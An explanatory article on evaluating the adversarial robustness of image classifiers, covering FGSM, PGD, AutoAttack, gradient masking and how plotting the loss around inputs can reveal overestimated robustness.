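# Checking adversarial robustness by plotting and measuring how a model relates to its adversarial examples

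## Why a model can look more robust than it is

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can label it wrongly after a change too small for a person to notice. Anyone who has the model can compute such a change. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes, and researchers measure it mostly by attacking the model. They run an algorithm that searches around each test image for an altered version the model gets wrong, and they count the images for which the search fails. That count depends on the search as well as on the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and one partially, each within the limits its designers had set for attacks.

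### Terms

An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. The limit is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most image work, the attacker aims for any wrong label and knows everything about the model, including its weights and defence (a white-box attack). The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, which is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. With ε = 8/255, a pixel can move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers seldom face such a simple limit, but they think a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

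Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack, so it depends on which attack is used.

Most attacks use the input gradient. The loss L(x, y) grows as the model gives the correct label y less probability, and is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights as in training. The resulting gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss.

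### The attack as a maximisation

Finding an adversarial example then becomes a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved it in one step. They replaced the loss by its linear approximation at x, and over a box a linear function is largest at a corner, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

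x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM's answer is exact for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the method's linear approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than optimality.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

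Here Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the allowed region. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, starting from either the original input or a random point in the region.

A loss with a single variable shows how both methods can miss. Let the allowed region be −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 and the loss

L(δ) = 0.1 + 0.2δ + 0.5δ² − 0.6δ³

and let the model misclassify wherever the loss exceeds 0.693 (the cross-entropy at which a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of one half). The slope at δ = 0 is 0.2, so FGSM moves right, all the way to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.2. PGD from 0 with small steps also moves right and stops where the slope reaches zero, at δ ≈ 0.71, with a loss of about 0.28. Both attacks have failed, and an evaluator would count the input as robust. At δ = −1, however, the loss is 1.0, and every δ below about −0.87 is an adversarial example.

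The slope is also zero at δ ≈ −0.16, the bottom of a valley. PGD climbs to δ = −1 from any start left of this point and to δ = 0.71 from any start right of it. The left part makes up about 42% of the region, so a uniformly random start succeeds about 42% of the time, and five independent random starts all fail in about 6% of cases.

Nobody can compute that percentage for a real network, since even a small colour image has about three thousand dimensions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and started PGD from 100,000 random points for each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker using only gradients would do little better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima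 with higher loss might exist. The conclusion has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose reported robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks in 2020, while other defences lost far more.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack settles the matter for its input. Anyone can check that the change stays within ε and watch the model give the wrong label. A failed attack leaves two possibilities open, because, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out, it cannot guarantee that no adversarial example lies within ε. The true robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs around which no adversarial example exists at all. Any attack misses some or none of those that exist, so

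measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

and every measured figure is an upper bound. Running a second attack, and counting an input as robust only if both fail on it, can lower the figure or leave it where it was.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that attack achieves. Nobody can compute this difference exactly, but a better attack gives a lower bound on it. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, had 75% accuracy in its original type of evaluation but less than 10% against the paper's gradient-free attack.

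Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, but only a proof gives a lower bound, and proofs are practical for few networks. One MNIST network, trained to make such proofs easier, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best attacks of 2020 reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. Most models have no proven lower bound, and their upper bound can be too high. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

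### AutoAttack

Two of those errors are a badly chosen step size and a loss that gives no usable gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack so that evaluators don't have to make such choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it.

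| Attack | How it searches | What it adds | Largest shortfall against the best attack on any one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy; the step starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, and the search resumes from the best point so far | No step size to choose | 89 points |
| APGD-DLR, targeted | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, on a ratio of score differences | Works where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes | under 12 points |
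| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class | A different objective, so it succeeds on different inputs | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries, using only the model's output scores | Needs no gradient | 70 points |

The last column shows why it helps to use all four attacks. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 89.48% and Square Attack left 35.82%, while APGD-DLR left 0%. Against another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 models without test-time randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

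By 2024 AutoAttack had become the mainstream benchmark. Croce and Hein had proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence and said it was not the ultimate attack. The robust accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

### Gradient masking

Many of the inflated figures are caused by gradient masking, in which a model's input gradients do not lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* only for masking that results from a defence's design, and they found it in seven of the nine defences they examined.

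Gradient-based attacks can fail because the gradient vanishes. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct label approaches one, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying the logits (the raw class scores) by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work again. APGD-DLR avoids the problem because its loss is a ratio of score differences, so the constant cancels. Gradients can also explode in defences that chain many network evaluations together.

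Other defences use a non-differentiable operation, which stops an attacker from computing a useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that record which thresholds it exceeds. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward as usual but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Under this attack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples) with the encoding fell from 80% to 30%, lower than that of a model trained the same way without it.

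Randomness is a further cause. If a model drops neurons at random or resizes its input at random, one gradient reflects one draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation, EoT, averages over T draws z₁, …, z_T before each step:

g = (1/T) · Σₜ ∇ₓL(x, y; zₜ)

Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence, stochastic activation pruning, to 0% at ε = 0.031 using ten draws per step. The defence's original evaluation used a single gradient step.

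Finally, the gradient can exist, be stable, and point the wrong way, as it does at δ = 0 in the one-variable example. Training alone can cause this. The best-known case is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on FGSM examples resists one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compared two CIFAR-10 models trained with the same FGSM recipe at ε = 8/255. The model without catastrophic overfitting kept 33.5% accuracy against FGSM and 26% against AutoAttack. The model with it kept 73% against FGSM and 0% against both PGD and AutoAttack. Gomes also found that the loss of a masked network rises sharply near the input along the gradient direction and then drops quickly, so a full-size step jumps over the peak.

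Training for an unrelated purpose can have a similar effect. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. At some noise settings, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten iterations. Earlier researchers had taken such a plateau as a gain in robustness.

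### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
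- Attacks with no limit on the change fall short of 100% success, although such an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square.
- Random sampling within the allowed region, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not bring more success.

A black-box attack showed that thermometer encoding was less robust than it had looked. Examples computed on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under its designers' own white-box attack. In the one-variable example, about 7% of the region is adversarial, so a few dozen random samples would very probably include an adversarial example that PGD misses when it starts from 0. Widening the region would not help that PGD run, since it would still stop at 0.71. Comparing FGSM with PGD would not raise suspicion either, because both fail and PGD reaches the higher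 loss.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later authors used it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network. According to its designers' tests, this defence shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60%. With EoT over 25 draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in every variant they attacked with PGD and EoT, but they caution that adding EoT to the checklist would not catch all masking either.

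These warning signs can also appear when little is wrong. On the MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of 93.32%, the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack lowered it only to 94.88%. The proof shows that the gradient attack overestimated robustness by less than two points, so the size of the gap between attacks matters at least as much as which attack is stronger.

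The checklist can miss gradient masking, and nobody can predict how much each further attack will lower the bound, so there is reason to look at the model more directly. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) traces inflated PGD scores under a popular training method to gradient masking. It recommends quantifying or plotting the relationship between a model and its adversarial examples, as a complement to running different attacks. Other checks test the attack itself. Both kinds of check are meant to help determine whether high robust accuracy reflects a robust model or an inadequate attack. This is close to the question Uesato and colleagues raised in 2018 of whether an evaluation would have found adversarial examples if they existed.

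## How to plot the loss around an input

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an evaluator can't plot the loss over the whole region that an attack searches. Instead, they plot it over a slice, which cuts through that region along one or two chosen directions. On a two-dimensional slice, the loss forms a surface. The evaluator can then see whether the loss climbs steadily towards a misclassification, stays flat, or breaks up into small peaks where an attack could get stuck.

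### The procedure

Take an input x that the model correctly classifies as y, and two directions d₁ and d₂, each also a list of 3,072 numbers. The height of the surface at map position (a, b) is

S(a, b) = L(x + a·d₁ + b·d₂, y)

1. Scale the directions so that a and b have a known meaning. If every entry of d₁ is +1 or −1 (a sign vector), every pixel moves by a.
2. Choose evenly spaced values for a and b, such as 41 of each from −ε to ε.
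3. At each grid point, clip the pixels to their valid range and run the whole defence, including any preprocessing. Store the loss, the predicted class and the largest change to any pixel.
4. Draw the surface, mark x, and draw the line along which the largest pixel change equals ε.

When both directions of the plot are sign vectors, moving a along one and b along the other changes some pixels by a + b and others by a − b. The largest change is therefore |a| + |b|, and the allowed region is usually a diamond rather than a square. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) draws this diamond on its plots. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) lets the coefficients of two sign vectors each run from −8/255 to 8/255, so pixels move by 16/255 at some corners of the map, and half of the map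 lies outside the threat model.

### Which directions to choose

Plotting the loss along the gradient's sign and a random sign vector shows how the loss changes in the direction of a one-step attack. The line b = 0 follows FGSM exactly and reaches FGSM's result at a = ε. The early peak and quick drop that Gomes found in masked networks would appear on this line, and a completely flat line suggests a vanished gradient. Eustratiadis and colleagues take their second sign vector from a direction orthogonal to the gradient, while You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, pair the gradient with a random direction. If the gradient points the wrong way, the plot does too, and it misses adversarial examples elsewhere in the region.

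Using the perturbation that PGD found as d₁ shows the loss between the input and the point where the attack stopped. Gowal and colleagues pair the worst perturbation from PGD-40 with a random sign vector. PGD usually takes a curved path to its stopping point, so a dip in the loss along the straight line may not have obstructed the attack. If PGD failed, there is also no particular reason to expect an adversarial example in the slice. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) plots such slices for four CIFAR-10 images on which PGD had failed, despite 200 steps and 20 restarts, while a stronger attack had succeeded. The surfaces were rather smooth, which the paper counts as weak evidence against gradient masking, but PGD had still missed an adversarial example for each image.

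When some attack has succeeded, its adversarial example x′ gives a more informative axis, d₁ = x′ − x. The map then certainly contains a misclassification, at a = 1, and the surface shows whether a slope leads there from x. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a slice like this, with a random orthogonal direction as the second axis. To make a random vector r orthogonal, subtract its component along d₁ and rescale the result to the length of d₁:

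d₂ = r − [(r·d₁)/(d₁·d₁)]·d₁

If all attacks have failed, an evaluator can try an adversarial example computed on a different model or one found with a larger ε. An x′ found with a larger ε lies outside the line that marks the original ε, but the slope towards it can still be informative.

Plotting the loss along two random directions reveals the least about nearby adversarial examples. To a first approximation, a step of size ε along the gradient's sign raises the loss by ε·Σ|gᵢ|, where the gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. A step of the same size along a random sign vector typically changes the loss by only ε·√(Σgᵢ²). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55 times less. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) analyze a related case, in which a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy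 copies of an image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, a typical noisy copy is at a Euclidean distance of 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

Plots of real networks show the same contrast. In both *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) and *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019), the decision boundary is far from the input along a random direction and close along directions found by attacks. A random slice is still useful as a control. An ordinary network's loss should look nearly flat in it, so visible jaggedness means the loss is probably rough in most directions.

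### Loss, scale and range

Most attacks try to increase cross-entropy, but a plot of it can look flat even where the logits are changing. In a two-class model where the correct class leads by m logits, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). As m falls from 20 to 10, halfway to the decision boundary, the loss rises from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, and both values look like zero on a plot. Gowal and colleagues plot the margin itself, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is negative exactly where the model misclassifies. Plotting both helps, because a flat cross-entropy surface where the margin slopes suggests that the attack needs a different loss.

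Plots that compare models should use the same vertical scale. Plotting software usually stretches each surface to fill its axis, so a loss that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 can look as uneven as one that varies between 0 and 5. Even on a shared scale, scaling up a model's logits also scales up its margins. The line of zero margin doesn't move, so it allows a fairer comparison. A reference surface also helps. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the nine highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, to show what the surfaces of strong, unmasked models look like.

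The range should include both positive and negative values of a and b. The plots in You and Lee run from 0 to 8/255 on both axes, which covers only a quarter of the map. In the one-variable example of the previous section, a plot from δ = 0 to δ = 1 would leave out every adversarial example. Extending the range a little beyond ε shows whether the decision boundary lies just outside the limit.

Grid spacing limits how much roughness a plot can show. With ε = 8/255, 41 points from −ε to ε are 0.4 brightness steps apart, and the loss can rise and fall between two of them without the plot showing it. Replotting a small patch at a much finer spacing takes little compute, and if the patch's shape changes, the original grid was too coarse.

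### Which inputs to show

Most published papers plot the loss around very few inputs. Eustratiadis and colleagues use one correctly classified image for each defence, and Gowal and colleagues use the first two images of the test set. Taking the first images is a good rule because it prevents anyone from choosing the best-looking surfaces, but two images are a small sample. If gradient masking affects one input in ten, two random inputs will both be unaffected 81% of the time, and an evaluator needs 29 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one affected input.

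It is better to choose some inputs by a fixed rule and others because attacks disagree on them, as in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. Masking is most likely to be visible around an input where PGD failed and another attack succeeded, and the adversarial example found by the successful attack can define one axis of the plot.

A plot of one sample gives only a limited view of the data, as You and Lee acknowledge. For 1,000 test images, they also compute the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input), which measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Their training method generally lowered this eigenvalue. Of the two models they plotted, the one with the flatter surface was also more accurate against AutoAttack, at 39.85% or 41.53% depending on the training schedule, compared with 37.22%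 for the other. However, a low eigenvalue does not prove robustness, because large logits can reduce both the slope and the curvature of cross-entropy.

### Models with random behaviour

A random model's loss changes each time it runs, so the evaluator plots three surfaces. The raw surface uses a new random draw at every grid point, so it can look rough even if each draw gives a smooth network. The fixed surface uses the same draw at every point, which makes the model deterministic. Resetting the random seed once per batch may not achieve this, because each image in the batch can still receive its own noise. The EoT surface shows the mean loss over T draws at each point. With 128 independent draws, the random error at each point is about eleven times smaller than with one.

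| Raw surface | Fixed draw | EoT average | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Smooth | Smooth | The roughness comes from changing draws; attack with EoT |
| Rough | Rough | Smooth | Each draw is rough in different places; EoT helps if it uses enough draws |
| Rough | Rough | Rough | The draws share their roughness, or T is too small; increase T, then try smoothing over nearby inputs |

Smoothing averages over slightly shifted copies of the input, whereas EoT averages over the model's random draws at a single input. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested both on parametric noise injection, a defence that Popovic and colleagues had also attacked. On CIFAR-10, the defended model's accuracy against PGD-10 was 50.6%. EoT with 16 draws reduced this to 49.1% and smoothing with 16 shifted copies reduced it to 48.7%, but using both reduced it to 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues also found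 rough loss surfaces in two defences without randomness, where EoT has nothing to average.

A 41 × 41 grid needs 1,681 evaluations of the model, about a third of what Square Attack uses on one image. With 128 draws per point, it needs 215,168, about what Square Attack uses on 43 images. The evaluations are independent and need no gradients, so they run well in large batches. Using the same 128 seeds at every point also saves work, because the results for any one seed already form a fixed surface. The raw surface then takes only another 1,681 evaluations. A 21 × 21 grid with 128 draws per point takes 56,448 evaluations and is often enough for a first look.

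### Profiles and church windows

One-dimensional profiles give up the second axis in exchange for many more inputs. For N test inputs, let sᵢ be the sign of the gradient at xᵢ and plot

P(t) = (1/N)·Σ L(xᵢ + t·sᵢ, yᵢ)

against t. At t = ε, the curve gives the average loss after FGSM. For 1,000 inputs and 41 values of t, the cost is 41,000 evaluations and one gradient per input. If the curve rises early and falls before ε, full-size steps are overshooting on many inputs. The average can also conceal this, because peaks at different distances merge into a broad hump and a few very large losses can dominate the mean. Adding the median and the share of inputs misclassified at each t guards against both problems.

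The choice of direction matters as much for a profile as for a surface. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) plots profiles along random Gaussian noise. It also plots a different loss, the distance between the model's explanation of a noisy image and a target explanation. A flat curve of this type is little evidence of whether gradients lead to adversarial examples.

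Decision-region plots, also called church window plots after stained glass, keep the two-dimensional grid but colour each point by the predicted class. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) describe Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's convention, in which the horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction, the vertical axis is orthogonal to it, and white marks the correct class. Their own plots, for a galaxy classifier, use the network's internal representation instead of pixels and rescale each axis to run from −1 to 1 for each image. They warn that this rescaling makes distances in different plots incomparable. Keeping the axes in pixel units and drawing the line for ε avoids the problem.

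A single window can be misleading because the orthogonal direction is arbitrary. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) draws four windows for each adversarial direction, using a different random perpendicular in each. Ford and colleagues make the choice less arbitrary by plotting the plane through three points: a clean image, an error produced by random noise, and an error found by PGD. In their CIFAR-10 example, both errors belong to one connected region. The PGD error is 0.159 from the clean image, while typical noisy images are 2.22 away, so the attacker's region looks very small in a window wide enough to include the noise.

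*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries along the visual hierarchy* (2026), which compares a filter modelled on the retina with other defences, uses a more recent variant with a 41 × 41 grid. One axis is the average gradient over ten noisy copies of the image, and the other is the part of the raw gradient orthogonal to that average. For defences that transform the image, such as JPEG compression, the paper transforms the test images first and plots the loss around the transformed images. An attacker changes the image before the transformation, so these plots leave out the step that may be masking the gradient.

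A church window shows where misclassifications are but not whether the loss rises toward them. If the allowed region contains a patch of the wrong class and the loss around x is flat or falls toward that patch, gradient masking is a likely explanation. An all-white region means only that no grid point on that plane was misclassified. Step 3 of the procedure stores the predicted class along with the loss, so the window can be drawn without running the model again.

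### Plots over the weights

Many papers plot a loss landscape of another sort, in which the data stay fixed and the network's weights θ change:

W(α, β) = L(θ + α·θ₁ + β·θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are directions in weight space. Such plots help researchers study training, which changes the weights, whereas an attack changes the input.

Weight-space plots have a scaling problem of their own. In a network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output, provided the biases are adjusted to match. A random step of fixed size is then relatively small for one layer and large for the other, so two networks that compute the same function get different plots. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, introduced filter normalisation to correct this. A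 filter is the group of weights that computes one output channel. For each filter f, they rescale the matching part of the random direction to the filter's own length:

d_f ← d_f · ‖θ_f‖ / ‖d_f‖

Among the networks compared, those with flatter loss surfaces after filter normalisation tended to have lower test error. A slice through input space doesn't need filter normalisation, because pixels share one scale and ε already sets the step size.

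Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the loss on adversarial examples varies with the model's weights. With a larger ε, they found greater curvature, gradients that differed more between nearby sets of weights, and sharper minima at the end of training. One cause is that a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, which makes the gradient jump. These results help explain why adversarial training is hard to optimise. They also mean that a sharp weight-space plot is not a sign of gradient masking, since training against a stronger attacker can produce one.

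A flat plot of the loss over the weights is not conclusive evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) found that a flatter adversarial loss over the weights was associated with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. This finding is about how well robustness carries over to new images. If gradient masking makes the attack fail, the measured adversarial loss can be low for every nearby set of weights, and the plot will be flat even if the model is not robust. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared loss surfaces over the weights and over the input, and found that robustness had no clear relation to the former but a strong one to the latter.

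Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, pre-train vision transformers to reconstruct clean images from partly hidden adversarial ones. They plot the loss over the weights to show that the resulting robustness does not come from gradient masking. They report that all the surfaces are smooth and that local averages estimate the gradient well, "which means the gradient is masked", apparently a slip for "not masked". However, gradient masking concerns the gradient with respect to the input, and these plots show the gradient with respect to the weights.

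A model with one weight w and one input x shows that the two can differ completely. Let s(x) be +1 when x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, and let the loss for the positive class be

L = log(1 + e^(−w·s(x)))

At x = 0.1, the loss as a function of w is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is smooth and has a nonzero slope everywhere. As a function of x, the loss is a step. With w = 2, it is 0.13 for x ≥ 0 and 2.13 for x < 0. If ε = 0.2, every x in [−0.1, 0) is an adversarial example, but the input gradient at x = 0.1 is zero, so FGSM and PGD started from that point stay there. Thermometer encoding works the same way, but with many thresholds.

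A smooth weight-space plot therefore cannot rule out gradient masking. In *MIMIR*, the surfaces look smooth for both its models and the comparison models, so the plots do not distinguish them. Its attack results are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer trained with the method had 56.63% accuracy against PGD and 56.31% against an attack designed around its training objective. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered accuracy to 53.18%.

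## What a plot can and cannot show

A plot of the loss around an input can show three shapes that each call for a different change to the attack. Spikes suggest that the gradient changes from one point to the next, a bump close to the input suggests that full-size steps overshoot, and a plateau suggests that the gradient is too small to follow. A smooth surface without any of these shapes is harder to interpret.

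### Spikes

When spikes in a plot come from a model making new random draws each time it runs, the same randomness adds noise to the gradients an attack uses. Discontinuous operations inside a network can also cause spikes, even in a model with no randomness.

Even small spikes can stop an attack. Measure the change δ in brightness steps, and let the loss along one direction be

L(δ) = 0.05δ + 0.02·sin(2πδ)

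Over eight brightness steps, the trend adds 0.4 to the loss, while the ripple never adds more than 0.02. But the ripple's slope reaches 0.126, more than twice the slope of the trend, so the loss is falling at about 37% of points. PGD starting at 0 with very small steps therefore climbs for only a third of a brightness step before it stops.

Eustratiadis and colleagues designed an attack for such surfaces that averages the gradient over 16 copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of s multiplies the ripple by e^(−2π²s²) and leaves the trend unchanged. With s = 0.5, less than 1% of the ripple remains and the loss rises everywhere. With s = 0.1, 82% remains and PGD still gets stuck. If the noise is very large, the copies lie too far from the image to show the local slope. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that their attack weakened when the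 noise was too small or too large.

All six plotted defences had rough surfaces. The table gives their robust accuracy, in percent, under attacks with and without smoothing on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Random? | PGD-10 | PGD-10, smoothed | PGD-100 | PGD-100, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | Yes | 49.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| Learn2Perturb | Yes | 56.1 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 18.2 |
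| SE-SNN | Yes | 39.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | Yes | 61.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| Anti-Adversaries | No | 63.2 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| k-Winner Takes All | No | 58.0 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 30.7 |

Weight-covariance alignment, which the same four researchers had published a year earlier, lost the most accuracy at 100 steps, 21 points. The two defences without randomness give the clearest evidence, because the smoothed attack on the other four also averages over random draws. k-Winner Takes All replaces the usual activation function with a discontinuous one. Ten smoothed steps, which need 160 gradients, left it with 33.1% accuracy, while 100 ordinary steps left it with 48.2%. Anti-Adversaries, which puts an extra layer in front of the network, had 43.9% accuracy after the smoothed steps and 43.6% after the ordinary ones. For this defence, extra steps helped the attack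 about as much as smoothing did with similar computation, but combining the two lowered accuracy much further.

The plots gave good reason to suspect all six defences, but they did not predict how much each one's robustness had been overestimated. At 100 steps, smoothing lowered one defence's accuracy by 1.4 points and another's by 21. For Learn2Perturb, most of the overestimate came from running the attack for only ten steps. Eustratiadis and colleagues ran the smoothed attack only on defences with rough surfaces, so their results don't show how much it would lower the accuracy of a model whose surface is already smooth.

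The plots revealed a problem that a common check, whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones, would have missed. ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the model's outputs, left all six defences with higher accuracy than the white-box attack PGD-10 did. For Anti-Adversaries, accuracy was 74.1% under ZOO and 63.2% under PGD-10. Rough surfaces make ZOO less effective too, and smoothing lowered accuracy under ZOO for every defence.

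### A bump near the input

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells). After catastrophic overfitting, the loss on all three datasets rose to a bump near the input, then flattened further along the FGSM direction. Networks from standard training also had distorted loss surfaces near the input, but without a consistent pattern.

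FGSM training always tests the model at the same distance from the input. The model can therefore learn to lower the loss at that distance and leave it high in between. Close to the input, the loss after a step of size t is roughly

L(t) ≈ L(0) + gt − ½ct²

where g is the initial slope and c measures how quickly the slope declines. The loss peaks at t = g/c and is back at its starting height at t = 2g/c. If the bump is narrow enough for 2g/c to be less than ε, a full FGSM step can land on a point with a lower loss than the original image. The approximation fails further out, where the surface flattens.

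A few surfaces could be unusual, but the same effect appears in test accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that had overfitted to FGSM at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with steps of different sizes.

| ε at test time | FGSM-trained, against FGSM | FGSM-trained, against PGD | PGD-trained, against FGSM | PGD-trained, against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
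| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |

A larger step should not make a model more accurate, so the jump from 38% to 91% is a clear sign that FGSM is overshooting. In the network trained on PGD examples, accuracy falls steadily as the step grows. Such a sweep needs one gradient per image and one further evaluation for each step size, so it usually takes less computation than a single surface. Negative steps are also worth including. In an overfitted network, Teymourian and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they moved 6/255 against the gradient's sign, but not when they moved 2/255.

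This bump invalidates an FGSM score but not necessarily a PGD score. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop at the bump, where the misclassified points are, which is why it reduced the overfitted network's accuracy to almost zero. An evaluator who sees a bump should check that PGD's step size is smaller than the distance from the input to the peak.

### Plateaus and saturated outputs

If the loss hardly changes anywhere within ε, it cannot rise enough to cause a misclassification. A plot covers only a slice of that region, so a flat plot does not prove that the model is robust. In You and Lee's comparison, though, the model with the flatter surface was more accurate against AutoAttack.

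Cross-entropy can also be flat because large logits push the correct class's probability almost to one. For example, if a two-class model's margin is 1 − 0.2t after t brightness steps in some direction, multiplying its logits by 100 has this effect until t is close to 5.

| Brightness steps t | Margin | Loss | Margin × 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 60 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
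| 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 1.04 | −60 | 60 |

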